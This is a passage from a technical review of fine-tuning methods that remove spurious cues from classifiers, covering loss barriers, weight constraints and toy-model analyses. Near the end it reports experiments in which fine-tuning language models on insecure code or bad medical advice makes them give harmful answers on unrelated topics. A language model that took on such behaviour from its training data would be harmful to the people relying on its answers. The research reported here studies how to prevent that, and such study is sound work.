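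Reordering does not remove every such false alarm. We can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and the next layer's by 0.1 without changing the output. In a network with one weight per layer, this turns the weights (1, 1) into (10, 0.1). The midpoint between the two is (5.5, 0.55), which multiplies the input by about 3 instead of 1. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proved that rescaling can make the barrier arbitrarily large and that, under further assumptions, no reordering of neurons prevents this. Lubana and colleagues argue that the problem is mostly theoretical, because ordinary training with weight decay tends to keep the size of the weights balanced across layers.

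Linear mode connectivity is easier to achieve between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version than between two unrelated networks. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), it typically appears when two networks share the early part of their training or after their neurons have been aligned. A fine-tuned network shares all of its early training with the pretrained one, so a low barrier between them is normal and a high one is informative.

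### Fine-tuning away a planted box

Lubana and colleagues used these ideas to examine whether fine-tuning changes what a network relies on. They call two networks mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of edits, such as removing the cue or randomising the object. A network that relies on the box and one that ignores it are mechanistically dissimilar, even if both are 98% accurate on images with the box.

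Read literally, this definition is all-or-nothing. In the toy model, randomising either input raises the loss with weights (0.5, 5) or (5, 0.5), so the two count as similar, although one fails on every conflicting image and the other on none. In the experiments, the size of the change in accuracy is what matters.

Their first experiment compared networks trained separately on CIFAR-10 with and without boxes. The straight line between them always had a barrier, even after reordering the neurons. A curved path did not. They built it from a third set of weights, W₁₂:

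W(t) = (1 − t)²·W₁ + 2t(1 − t)·W₁₂ + t²·W₂

and trained W₁₂ until the loss was low all along the curve. They also show that some low-loss path must exist if the network is slightly larger than the task requires. Low loss on one dataset did not mean that the whole path used the same features, though. Networks at different points on the curve responded differently when the box was moved or removed.

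VGG-13 and ResNet-18 were trained on CIFAR-10 with boxes added to the images, then fine-tuned for 100 passes over the original CIFAR-10, which has no boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the pretrained one on images with boxes, and it still relied on the box. The fine-tuning data was the entire cue-free dataset, so a shortage of clean images cannot explain this. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one became invariant to the box.

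Fine-tuning also changed the network, even with a small learning rate, when the box had predicted the label perfectly during pretraining. Lubana and colleagues explain that such a network had learned nothing about the objects, so it had to learn new features to classify images without boxes. An imperfect cue is harder to remove by fine-tuning because the network already does reasonably well without it.

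A large learning rate also distorts the pretrained features and makes fine-tuning much like training from scratch, which is a problem when clean images are scarce. The experiment for this case used a ResNet-18 trained on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images, some with boxes, and kept 2,500 images without boxes for the repair. In the version below, 60% of the training images had a box, always in the position that matched the class. All figures are accuracies, and the last column again measures agreement with the box.

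| Repair | No box | Box agrees | Box randomised | Object randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium rate (0.01) | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning, small rate (0.001) | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| New last layer | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| New last layer, then fine-tuning | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |
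| Training from scratch on the 2,500 images | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.7% |

After medium-rate fine-tuning, the network still follows the box 83.4% of the time when the object is random. Since one randomised box in ten matches the class by chance, the 23.6% accuracy with randomised boxes corresponds to only about 15% when box and object conflict.

The set-up makes this result less surprising. At 60%, about 19,000 of the original training images already had no box, and the network had still learned to use the box. Fine-tuning added 2,500 more images without a box. No image in either set had a box in the wrong place.

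Replacing the last layer helped somewhat, but when the object was random, the network still predicted the class indicated by the box more than half the time. The new layer started from random weights, so it did not inherit any weight on the box. The backbone had probably combined the box and the object into features that represent the class as a whole. If so, a last layer trained on objects alone would put weight on those features, which a box can also activate. Fine-tuning the whole network after training the new last layer, a method meant to protect pretrained features, lowered accuracy with a randomised box from 36.3% to 21.0%.

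After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with a medium learning rate, accuracy with a randomised box was 23.6% when 60% of the images had a box and 49.6% when 90% did, in line with the result for a perfect cue. With a small learning rate, it stayed between 15% and 18%. CIFAR-100 and the image pairs did not show the same improvement, so the CIFAR-10 result gives no reason to expect strong cues to be easier to remove.

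### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

The remedy that Lubana and colleagues propose is to force the network away from the region that is linearly connected to its old weights. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, minimises

loss = L_clean + L_barrier + (1/K)·L_invariance

where K is the number of classes. The three terms do different jobs:

- L_clean is the ordinary classification loss on the cue-free images. It keeps the network accurate.
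- L_barrier is the average of |1 − loss(W(t))| over random points on the line between the new and the old weights, with the loss measured on the original images, cue included. It raises the loss along the line to about 1, which creates a barrier. Without that target the term could grow for ever, because the classification loss has no maximum.
- L_invariance compares the features just before the last layer. For each class, it takes the average feature vector over the original images and the average over the cue-free images, and penalises the squared distance between them. It makes the features for a class the same with and without the cue.

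Both added terms use images that contain the cue, so the gradient no longer vanishes for the weights that respond to the cue. Training alternates between the barrier and invariance terms for 20 passes.

On CIFAR-10 the method nearly removed the network's reliance on the box. Accuracy was almost the same whether the box was absent, present or randomised, and when the object was randomised, the network's predictions matched the box about as often as chance. On images without boxes, the method was 1.6 points less accurate than medium-rate fine-tuning.

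The barrier term alone can lead a network to use the cue in reverse, because doing so creates a barrier. In the toy model, raising the loss to 1 halfway between the old and new weights requires a margin of about −0.5 there on agreeing images. The old margin is 5.5, so the new one has to be about −6.6. With w_c = 3, that means w_s ≈ −9.6, so the classifier treats the cue as evidence for the other class.

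Lubana and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they removed the invariance term. They paired CIFAR-10 pictures with matching pictures of clothing, with the cue in 80% of the training images, and accuracy was 71.3% without the cue but 20.1% with it. The invariance term prevents this. The barrier term's benefit depends on the dataset. With boxes in 70% of the images, removing the barrier term left accuracy with a randomised box almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 (72.1% against 72.3%), though the network followed the box more often when the object was random. On CIFAR-100, removing it reduced accuracy with a randomised box from 34.7% to 13.7%.

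Even the full method was less successful on CIFAR-100. When 60% of the training images had boxes, accuracy was 42.7% without the box, 65.0% with it and 36.4% with a randomised box. When 90% had boxes, the network's prediction still matched the box in 46% of the images with a random object, compared with 1% expected by chance.

The method needs two sets of labelled images, one with the cue and one without, but it doesn't need matched pairs of the same image. The other repairs in the comparison used only the 2,500 cue-free images, so part of the method's advantage may come from the extra data. All the tests used planted boxes or joined pictures. Backgrounds in photographs are harder to remove and vary much more, and the tests don't show how well the method would handle them.

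### What a loss barrier shows

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two trained networks are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss line connects them, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering the neurons. The fine-tuning experiments support this conjecture, since networks with a barrier between them also responded differently to the edited images.

They prove something different, for a network with one hidden layer and artificial data in which several features predict the label perfectly. As in the work of Shah and colleagues, a feature is more complex if separating the classes by that feature takes more straight pieces. The argument has three steps:

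1. If two networks with zero loss are linearly connected, each hidden neuron must be active on the same training inputs in both.
2. Gradient descent leads each network to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label in its training data. (They take this step from earlier work on simplicity bias.)
3. Neurons that detect features of different complexity are active on different shares of the inputs, so no reordering can make them match.

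It follows that two networks which rely on features of different complexity cannot be linearly connected. This is the converse of the conjecture, which says that networks separated by a barrier rely on different features. The paper presents the theorem as verifying the conjecture in a simple case, but proving the converse doesn't establish the conjecture. The paper's further observation that networks with matching activation patterns can be linearly connected is closer to what a proof of the conjecture would require.

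The theorem also allows networks that rely on different features of the same complexity to have no barrier between them. In the toy model, for example, the weights (0.5, 5) give a margin of 5.5 on images where the cue agrees, and the weights (3, 0) give 3. Every point on the line between these two sets of weights has a margin between 3 and 5.5, so there is no barrier, yet the first classifier fails on every conflicting image and the second on none. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception for linear models but argue that it rarely matters in practice, because training would normally pick up all the features of the same complexity together.

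A barrier that remains after aligning the neurons is reasonable evidence that fine-tuning has changed what the network relies on, but the absence of a barrier is weaker evidence that nothing has changed. Neither can replace the counterfactual test, which also shows whether the change was an improvement.

### Text classifiers in separate basins

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a similar link in language. They studied copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned the same way but with different random seeds, which set the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

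A classifier can do well on this task by checking whether the two sentences share the same words. That rule fails on "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", which share their main words but mean different things. A diagnostic dataset called HANS contains many such pairs. Classifiers with similar accuracy on ordinary examples differed widely in their accuracy on HANS.

Juneja and colleagues interpolated among the five best and five worst classifiers on the word-overlap part of HANS. Good classifiers were linearly connected, as were bad ones, but barriers separated the two groups. These barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary test examples, so detecting them did not require HANS. Mismatched neurons did not explain the barriers, since the neurons already matched according to the alignment method.

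They defined the convexity gap between two networks as the highest barrier on any segment of the line between them. Clustering the classifiers by this distance gave two main groups, or basins. A classifier's basin predicted its accuracy on the word-overlap test much better than the sharpness of the loss around it did. Classifiers in the smaller basin behaved as if word order did not matter. Those in the larger basin used sentence structure, but tended to adopt another faulty rule, that a sentence implies any complete phrase it contains. A classifier in the better basin for one cue could therefore still rely on a different one.

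During training on a second task, detecting duplicate questions, classifiers near the edge of the bad basin sometimes drifted into the good one, but those near the centre of the bad basin moved further in. More training on the same data is unlikely to help a classifier near the centre.

This result supports the idea that barriers separate networks with different strategies, but it isn't a test of fine-tuning on cue-free data. The classifiers differed only in their seeds, and the two basins differed somewhat in ordinary accuracy. Juneja and colleagues contrast their result with work on image classifiers, where separate runs from the same pretrained weights usually end in the same basin. For images, trying several seeds is therefore less likely to produce a network that avoids the cue.

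### Cue-free and balanced data

The zero-gradient argument depends on the cue being absent, so it doesn't apply to balanced data, where the cue is present but equally common in every class. In the toy model, half of the balanced fine-tuning images have x_s = y and half have x_s = −y. At the starting weights, the images whose cue conflicts with the label produce much larger gradients than those whose cue agrees with it, so w_s falls while w_c rises.

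The table compares the two kinds of data, again with a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay.

| Fine-tuning data | Steps until conflicting images are right | w_c after 10,000 steps | w_s after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-free | about 15,000 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Balanced | about 550 | 5.2 | 0.7 |

Images with lakes behind both kinds of bird are therefore more useful for this purpose than images with no lakes. If the cue is a watermark or a coloured square, balanced data are easy to make by pasting it onto images from every class.

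In experiments with planted cues, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that networks did better on images where the cue conflicted with the label after training in which the same cue was visible but predicted the label less well. Degrading the image did not reliably help if the cue still predicted the label. On CIFAR-10 with texture overlays, later fine-tuning on data where the cue was predictive quickly undid the improvement, so the data have to stay balanced through every stage of training.

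Lubana and colleagues trained the new last layer on cue-free images. They describe the last-layer method of Kirichenko and colleagues, Deep Feature Reweighting, as using data without the spurious cue, but it prescribes balanced data. The 36.3% with a randomised box comes from retraining the last layer on cue-free images, so it doesn't measure how well Deep Feature Reweighting works with balanced data.

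### What pretraining can and cannot fix

A better pretrained network still needs suitable fine-tuning data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a classifier fails on new images. It may have to extrapolate to something the training data never contained, such as night-time photographs after training on daytime ones. Or the images may contain only familiar things, but a correlation from the training data no longer holds. Their theorem suggests that pretraining should help only with extrapolation, because the fine-tuning data already determine what the classifier does with familiar inputs.

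One experiment used tinted ImageNet pictures. In the biased training set, half of the images had a tint that matched their class and half had a random tint. In the test set, all tints were random. The experiment compared fine-tuned networks with networks trained from scratch that had the same accuracy on the biased data. Pretraining gave almost no advantage on the randomly tinted test images, even when the last layer was trained before the rest was fine-tuned. It did give a clear advantage when only the test images were tinted, or when the test images were upside down.

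As a partial exception, pretraining helped somewhat more when 90% of the training images had the colour associated with their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network can generalise better from the few images that break the pattern, a task closer to extrapolation.

Pretraining and methods that correct for biased data can complement each other. One test used satellite images from later years than the training set, and accuracy also varied by region. Pretraining and last-layer retraining on balanced data each improved accuracy over the baseline in the region where it was lowest. They mostly corrected errors on different images, and combining them kept most of both gains.

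In CelebA, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a set of just 64 portraits by taking 32 portraits of women and using an image-editing model to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour. The editing model sometimes changed the eyes or skin too, so they kept only its changes to the hair. Within each pair, almost nothing except hair colour could then predict the label.

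They fine-tuned CLIP on these 64 images, starting from its classifier for the words "blond" and "non-blond". On average over 64 random choices of portraits, the resulting network had high overall accuracy and was more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust, but needed many more images to reach similar accuracy. Pretraining let the network generalise from a few women to everyone else, while the edited pairs kept gender and other traits from predicting hair colour.

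This experiment shows how to avoid learning a new cue, but the same approach can fail when a network already relies on gender. Adding a constant term b to the toy model's score shows why. Let y = +1 mean blond, and let x_s be +1 for women and −1 for men. If every image shows a woman, w_s and b always receive the same gradient. Starting from w_s = 5 and b = 0, training on equal numbers of blond and non-blond women moves them towards 2.5 and −2.5, which cancel out for women. For men, their combined contribution to the score is still −2.5 − 2.5 = −5, the same as before training, so the classifier still calls a blond man non-blond unless w_c exceeds 5. To repair an inherited reliance on gender, the fine-tuning set would need men with both hair colours as well as women.

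## Constraints that keep the weights close to the pretrained ones

Most researchers who study fine-tuning worry that training on a small new dataset can make a network lose useful features it learned from a much larger one. They therefore limit how far the weights may move from the pretrained weights W₀, or in which directions. The same limits can be applied when fine-tuning a classifier to remove a spurious cue, but they protect everything in W₀, including any reliance on that cue.

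### A penalty on the distance from W₀

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argued that weight decay should pull a pretrained network towards its pretrained weights instead of towards zero. Their method, L2-SP (SP for "starting point"), minimises

loss = L(W) + λ‖W − W₀‖²

where L is the loss on the fine-tuning data and λ is the strength of the pull. If the new task has different classes, the last layer is new and has no pretrained values, so they apply ordinary weight decay to that layer.

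The L2-SP penalty is designed to preserve general visual features while a network learns from little data. In one test, on 120 dog breeds with 100 training images each, it raised accuracy to 85.1%, from 81.4% with ordinary weight decay. When the original last layer was restored, the network trained with L2-SP scored 4.7 points below its original ImageNet accuracy, while the one trained with ordinary weight decay scored 14.1 points below.

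Their appendix derives where the penalty leaves the weights. Near the optimum, and along suitably chosen directions, the result is a weighted average of the old value and the value that the new data favour:

w = (h·w* + λ·w⁰) / (h + λ)

w⁰ is the pretrained value, w* is the value that minimises the fine-tuning loss alone, and h is the curvature, which measures how sharply that loss rises as the weight moves away from w*. The formula is approximate for a deep network, but it is exact for the toy model if we replace the logistic loss, which has no minimum there, with the squared loss (score − y)². With the squared loss, h on cue-free or balanced data is the average squared value of the weight's input.

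In cue-free data x_s is always 0, so h = 0 for the cue's weight and the formula gives w_s = w_s⁰. L2-SP therefore keeps the cue's weight at exactly 5 for any positive λ, whereas ordinary weight decay would slowly shrink it. L2-SP can also prevent w_c from eventually outgrowing w_s. With the logistic loss, any λ above about 0.0007 stops w_c before it reaches 5, however long training continues.

Balanced data have h = 1 and w* = 0 for the cue, so

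w_s = λ·w_s⁰ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, half of the old weight remains, giving w_s = 2.5 and w_c = 0.75, and the classifier still gets every conflicting image wrong. It gets them right only if λ is below about 0.22. If the cue appears in a tenth of the images, h falls to 0.1 and λ = 1 leaves w_s at about 4.5. The best setting for removing the cue is λ = 0, which is plain fine-tuning.

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine also tried a version that penalises changes more heavily in weights that mattered for the original task. It was no more accurate on the new tasks, though the network lost slightly less accuracy on the original one. It doesn't help with an inherited cue either, because if the cue affected the original predictions, the weights that detect it count as important and are penalised more heavily for changing.

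### Projection back towards W₀

Another way to keep the weights close is to set a maximum distance γ. Whenever an update takes the weights further than γ from W₀, projection moves them back along a straight line:

W ← W₀ + (W − W₀) / max(1, ‖W − W₀‖/γ)

Layers differ in how much they need to change, and searching for a good γ for each by hand is impractical. Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, therefore made the distances trainable. Their method, TPGM, alternates between three steps:

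1. Take an ordinary gradient step on the training data.
2. Freeze the weights and adjust each layer's γ to lower the loss on validation data.
3. Project each layer back to within its own γ.

The learned distances were smaller for layers near the input, which fits the common view that early layers hold general features. TPGM was built to preserve accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. After fine-tuning with TPGM on photographs from DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles, accuracy on sketches was a relative 22% higher than after plain fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the relative gain on sketches was 10%.

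In the toy model, the nearest weights with w_c = w_s are about 3.18 away from (0.5, 5). Any γ below 3.18 therefore leaves every conflicting image misclassified, whatever the fine-tuning data. With a balanced validation set, TPGM might select a larger γ, but any benefit would then come from loosening the constraint. Fine-tuning on cue-free data doesn't change w_s, so the projection has no change in w_s to limit.

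The theory behind TPGM depends on the same assumption about W₀. Tian and colleagues bound the expected error of a linear model with two terms, one for input directions that the training data cover and one for directions they don't. The second term is never smaller than ε times the typical size of the input in the uncovered directions, where ε is the distance between the pretrained weights and the true ones. The bound is useful when ε is small, but a spurious cue inherited from pretraining makes ε large.

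Selective projection decay, from *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024), applies the pull only some of the time. L2-SP penalises every weight at every step, so a λ strong enough to matter can prevent the network from fitting the new data. The selective version first computes

c = −g·(W − W₀)

where g is the current gradient. If c is negative, the next gradient step would itself bring the weights closer to W₀, and only then does the method add a pull of its own. The strength of the pull depends on how much the distance has just grown. As Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, explain, a strength of 1 returns the weights to their previous distance from W₀, while larger values pull them closer.

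This rule does less harm to a repair than L2-SP does. When the toy model trains on balanced data with the squared loss, every step moves it further from W₀, so c stays positive and the pull never starts. The cue's weight w_s falls to 0, as in plain fine-tuning. This fall comes entirely from the balanced data, though, and with cue-free data w_s stays at 5 as before.

Huang and colleagues found that some parts of a network benefit from a tighter constraint than others. They adapted pretrained vision-language models to control robots and tested them on unfamiliar versions of simulated tasks. Full fine-tuning scored 8.9%, a uniform constraint 13.6%, and freezing one of the two vision encoders 33.6%. On a second benchmark, freezing that encoder made almost no difference. Their method constrains the early vision layers tightly and loosens the constraint towards the later language layers. This makes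 sense if the pretrained visual features are sound. But Tsoy and Konstantinov found that image classifiers encode cues in the backbone, so the same schedule could also preserve a spurious cue inherited from pretraining.

### Training the last layer first

Plain fine-tuning usually starts with a new, random last layer on top of a pretrained backbone. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared it with linear probing, which trains the new last layer while the backbone stays frozen. They tested both methods on images like the training images (in-distribution) and on a different kind (out-of-distribution). For example, they trained a network on satellite images of North America and tested it on images of Africa and Europe.

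| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Plain fine-tuning was about 2 points better than linear probing on in-distribution images but, on average over ten distribution shifts, 7 points worse on out-of-distribution images.

Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a two-layer linear network. A randomly initialized last layer has to change a lot, and the backbone's features change along with it, but only in the directions that the training images span. The last layer adapts to the changed features and then works badly on images whose features have changed less. Training the last layer first leaves little for the backbone to correct. On one set of animal images, this reduced the average change in the features by a factor of about 20.

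The method was built to protect good features, and linear probing lost its advantage when the features were worse. With a weaker pretrained backbone, plain fine-tuning also did better than linear probing on unfamiliar animals (71% against 66%).

Protecting the backbone is a bad idea when it mixes the cue with the core feature. Suppose it outputs a single feature, f = 0.5·x_c + 5·x_s, and the last layer multiplies f by a number v, which starts at 1. On cue-free images f is only 0.5·y, so linear probing with the squared loss raises v to 2. The score becomes x_c + 10·x_s, which doubles the cue's weight from 5 to 10. Because the loss is already zero, later fine-tuning changes nothing. Plain fine-tuning from v = 1 would raise both v and the weight of x_c inside the feature, leaving the cue with a total weight of about 6.

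If the backbone represented the two inputs as separate features, a last layer trained from zero on cue-free images would put no weight on the cue. Real backbones probably separate them only partly. In the planted-box experiments of Lubana and colleagues, a new last layer reduced but did not eliminate reliance on the box, and fine-tuning the whole network afterwards undid this reduction.

### Rotations and orthogonal updates

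Other methods allow large changes but restrict their direction. Orthogonal fine-tuning, first developed for image generators, multiplies the pretrained weights of a layer by a rotation:

W = R·W₀, with RᵀR = I

If w_i and w_j are the incoming weights of two neurons, stored as columns of W₀, then

(R·w_i)ᵀ(R·w_j) = w_iᵀRᵀR·w_j = w_iᵀw_j

so the length of each neuron's weight vector and the angles between neurons stay the same. The method is meant to protect these relations between neurons, on the theory that they carry much of what the network has learned. It doesn't fix which inputs the neurons respond to.

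OPLoRA, by Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, protects the strongest parts of W₀ itself. It builds on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes W₀ and trains an update ΔW = BA, where B and A are thin matrices with few entries. It also uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W₀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the input lies along v_i and produces an output along u_i, scaled by the singular value σ_i. OPLoRA keeps the update away from the k parts with the largest singular values. If U and V contain the first k vectors u_i and v_i as columns, the update is

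ΔW = (I − UUᵀ)·B·A·(I − VVᵀ)

The right-hand factor maps each protected v_i to zero, so ΔW·v_i = 0 and W·v_i = W₀·v_i = σ_i·u_i. The left-hand factor does the same for each u_i. The k strongest parts therefore stay exactly the same, whatever values B and A take.

Xiong and Xie designed OPLoRA to stop language models from forgetting general abilities. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on commonsense questions, then tested it on mathematics, programming and reading. With k = 128, the model scored 0.2 to 0.8 points higher on these tests than with ordinary LoRA. If one of the protected parts encodes an inherited cue, OPLoRA is guaranteed to preserve that cue too.

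The argument doesn't depend on singular values. Let ⟨A, B⟩ be the inner product of two weight matrices, the sum of the products of their matching entries. If an update is orthogonal to W₀, so that ⟨ΔW, W₀⟩ = 0, then

⟨W, W₀⟩ = ⟨W₀, W₀⟩ + ⟨ΔW, W₀⟩ = ‖W₀‖²

The component of W along W₀ is W₀ itself, in full. The update has only added something beside it. For OPLoRA the same holds for the protected part of W₀. (Making the new weights, instead of the update, orthogonal to W₀ is a different constraint.)

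In the toy model, the weights start at w_c = 0.5 and w_s = 5. An orthogonal update keeps 0.5·w_c + 5·w_s at 25.25, so reducing w_s by 1 requires raising w_c by 10. The next table shows the weights that minimise the squared loss under each constraint.

| Constraint | w_c and w_s, cue-free data | w_c and w_s, balanced data | Conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 and 5.00 | 1.00 and 0.00 | right with balanced data |
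| L2-SP, λ = 1 | 0.75 and 5.00 | 0.75 and 2.50 | wrong with both |
| Distance of at most 1 | 1.00 and 5.00 | 0.60 and 4.00 | wrong with both |
| Update orthogonal to W₀ | 1.00 and 4.95 | 1.49 and 4.90 | wrong with both |
| Rotation of W₀ | 1.00 and 4.92 | 5.02 and 0.00 | right with balanced data |

None of the constraints removes the cue when the data doesn't contain it. With balanced data, three of the constraints keep much of a cue that plain fine-tuning would have removed.

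Rotation is the exception, because it fixes the length of the weight vector but not its direction. The logistic loss always falls as w_c grows, so with this loss, rotation would eventually remove the cue even on cue-free data. This is because the toy model has a single neuron, whose weight on the cue must shrink as its weight on the core feature grows. In a real layer, one rotation has to turn thousands of neurons at once, and nothing guarantees that their weights on the cue will shrink as their weights on the core features grow.

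### Cues that come from the fine-tuning data

The same constraints can help when the pretrained model is sound and the fine-tuning data introduce the cue. Suppose the pretrained weights are w_c = 3 and w_s = 0. Then w_c − w_s can fall by at most √2·γ within a distance γ of this point. Conflicting images are therefore guaranteed to stay correctly classified for any γ below 2.12, even if the cue agrees with the label in every fine-tuning image. However, the constraint also limits useful learning.

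It would be better to remove only the part of the update that encodes the cue. Two papers from 2026 try this, both with language models, so their results may not apply to image classifiers.

The first is by Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*. They fine-tuned three models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters on four text classification tasks. One task was to detect toxic comments, where mentions of certain social groups tend to occur with the toxic label. They then decomposed the finished update into its singular parts, kept only the largest, and added these back to the original weights:

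W = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k·u_k·v_kᵀ

where the σ, u and v now belong to ΔW. There was no further training. They measured the gap in accuracy between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that don't. In all 12 combinations of model and task, they could reduce the gap by 23% to 68% while losing less than 2 points of accuracy, by keeping 5% to 20% of the singular values. (The abstract mentions a reduction of up to five times, but the largest in the paper's table of results is about three times.)

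Two controls suggest that the order of the singular values matters. Keeping the parts with the smallest singular values lowered accuracy faster than it narrowed the gap, and keeping a random selection of parts gave results in between. Training with LoRA, which limits the update's rank from the start, didn't reduce the gap in the same way.

Sun and Troitskii suggest that fine-tuning stores the main task in the large parts of the update and weaker, less consistent patterns in the small ones. They acknowledge that removing most of an update also moves the model back towards W₀, which had not learned the shortcut, and that they can't say how much of the improvement comes from this. When they added a marker to every negative film review but to no positive ones, truncation helped only by undoing the fine-tuning, and accuracy on balanced data rose from about 51% to the original model's 87% as the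 gap closed.

The paper describes the method as needing no group labels. The truncation itself needs none, but the amount to keep was chosen by measuring the gap on validation data, which requires group labels. Truncation would also not help with a cue inherited from pretraining, since it moves the network closer to the pretrained weights, which contain that cue.

GRASP, the method of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, intervenes during training and removes the opposite end of the update:

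1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA.
2. At each adapted layer, find the largest singular part of the update, with directions u and v. Discard everything else from this first run.
3. Start again from W₀, and at every step subtract from the gradient g its component along that part: g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩·uvᵀ.

This keeps uᵀWv at its pretrained value (approximately, with the usual optimisers), so fine-tuning can't add reliance on these directions. Finding the directions requires no labels. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the largest part is close to the unwanted trait if three conditions hold: the trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, the task spreads its effect over many directions, and the trait's push is much stronger than the task's.

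GRASP was tested on three datasets. Two contain insecure code and bad medical advice, and training on either makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The third contains right-leaning financial posts, and training on it shifts a model's answers on other political topics.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted answers, plain | Unwanted answers, GRASP | Task score, plain | Task score, GRASP |
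|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 59.1% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The first result is less striking when incoherent answers are excluded, because the rate for plain fine-tuning is then 4.0%. In the third experiment, the original model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time, so GRASP prevented a little over half of the shift. The original model also scored 1.69 on financial content, so both kinds of fine-tuning made it worse at the task.

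For an inherited cue, GRASP has the same flaw as the other constraints. In the toy model, removing the gradient along the cue's direction freezes w_s at its starting value, which is ideal if that value is 0 but useless if it is 5.

The two papers place the cue at opposite ends of the update, but they don't necessarily contradict each other, because they assume different kinds of cue. GRASP is meant for a trait that runs through every example and dominates the update, while truncation works if the shortcut is weaker and less consistent than the task. A background that matches the label in 95% of images, and that the network learns first, seems closer to the kind of trait GRASP is meant for. This is a guess, and removing the wrong end could damage the bird features and leave the network relying on the background.

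### Learning a new feature while keeping the old ones

A repair may also require the network to learn a core feature that it lacks. Boursier and Flammarion studied how to add a feature without damaging those already learned in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026). In their setup, the correct output is a sum of m + 1 features. The pretrained network has m of them, each represented by one hidden neuron, and one spare neuron with very small weights in a random direction.

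Two-timescale fine-tuning gives the last layer a much higher learning rate than the hidden layer. In the limit where the last layer learns infinitely faster, it is always optimal for the current hidden neurons. The length of each hidden neuron's weight vector then stays constant, and its direction changes at a speed proportional to 1/length². The spare neuron has a very short weight vector, so it turns quickly towards the missing feature while the others hardly move.

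They prove that the spare neuron finds the missing feature with high probability if the features are orthogonal and the input dimension d is at least on the order of m². The number of examples it needs is proportional to d and doesn't depend on m, whereas learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of m·d examples.

In a simulation with 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples, two-timescale fine-tuning and L2-SP both learned the new feature and kept the old ones almost intact. Plain fine-tuning distorted the old features from the start. Training the last layer first only delayed the distortion, because the last layer had to change again once the new feature appeared. The distortion did damage even though the old neurons still had a cosine similarity of about 0.997 with their original directions.

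Kumar and colleagues found the reverse on their animal images, where training the last layer first worked better than an explicit penalty or a higher learning rate for the last layer. The results may differ because their backbone already had most of the features it needed, while the simulated network lacked one that it needed.

L2-SP did well in the simulation only because Boursier and Flammarion applied the penalty to the hidden layer alone. Penalising all the weights made the results much worse. An unpenalised last layer can stop using an inherited cue even if the backbone still contains it. In the toy model, where w_s belongs to the last layer, exempting that layer from the penalty lets balanced data bring w_s down to 0.

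In a further simulation, closer to this situation, the network had learned 20 features in an actual pretraining run, and the new task used only 10 of them plus a new one. Two-timescale fine-tuning and L2-SP again learned the new feature with little distortion. But the 10 unused features were irrelevant to the new task, whereas a spurious cue in skewed data predicts the label, so training could lead a free last layer to keep using it.

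## Constraints that make the new weights orthogonal to the old ones

Constraints that preserve the pretrained weights also preserve any spurious cue stored in them. If the pretrained weights encode such a cue, we can instead constrain the new weights to be orthogonal to the old ones, so that the network has to use other features of the images.

This works in the toy model. The old weights are w_c = 0.5 and w_s = 5, so new weights are orthogonal to them if

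0.5·w_c + 5·w_s = 0, or w_s = −0.1·w_c

If training makes w_c positive, the margin is 0.9·w_c on images where the cue agrees with the label and 1.1·w_c on images where it conflicts. The classifier therefore classifies both kinds of image correctly, even if the fine-tuning images never contained the cue. An orthogonal update, as in OPLoRA, has the opposite effect because it keeps W₀ and adds to it.

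The toy model makes the idea look better than it is. It has only one input for the cue, and the old weights point almost entirely along that input. A real network can detect a lake in many ways, and its old weights also detect birds.

### What is orthogonal to what

A network has many weight matrices, so "orthogonal to the old weights" can mean several things. The table compares three versions for a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs (65,536 weights).

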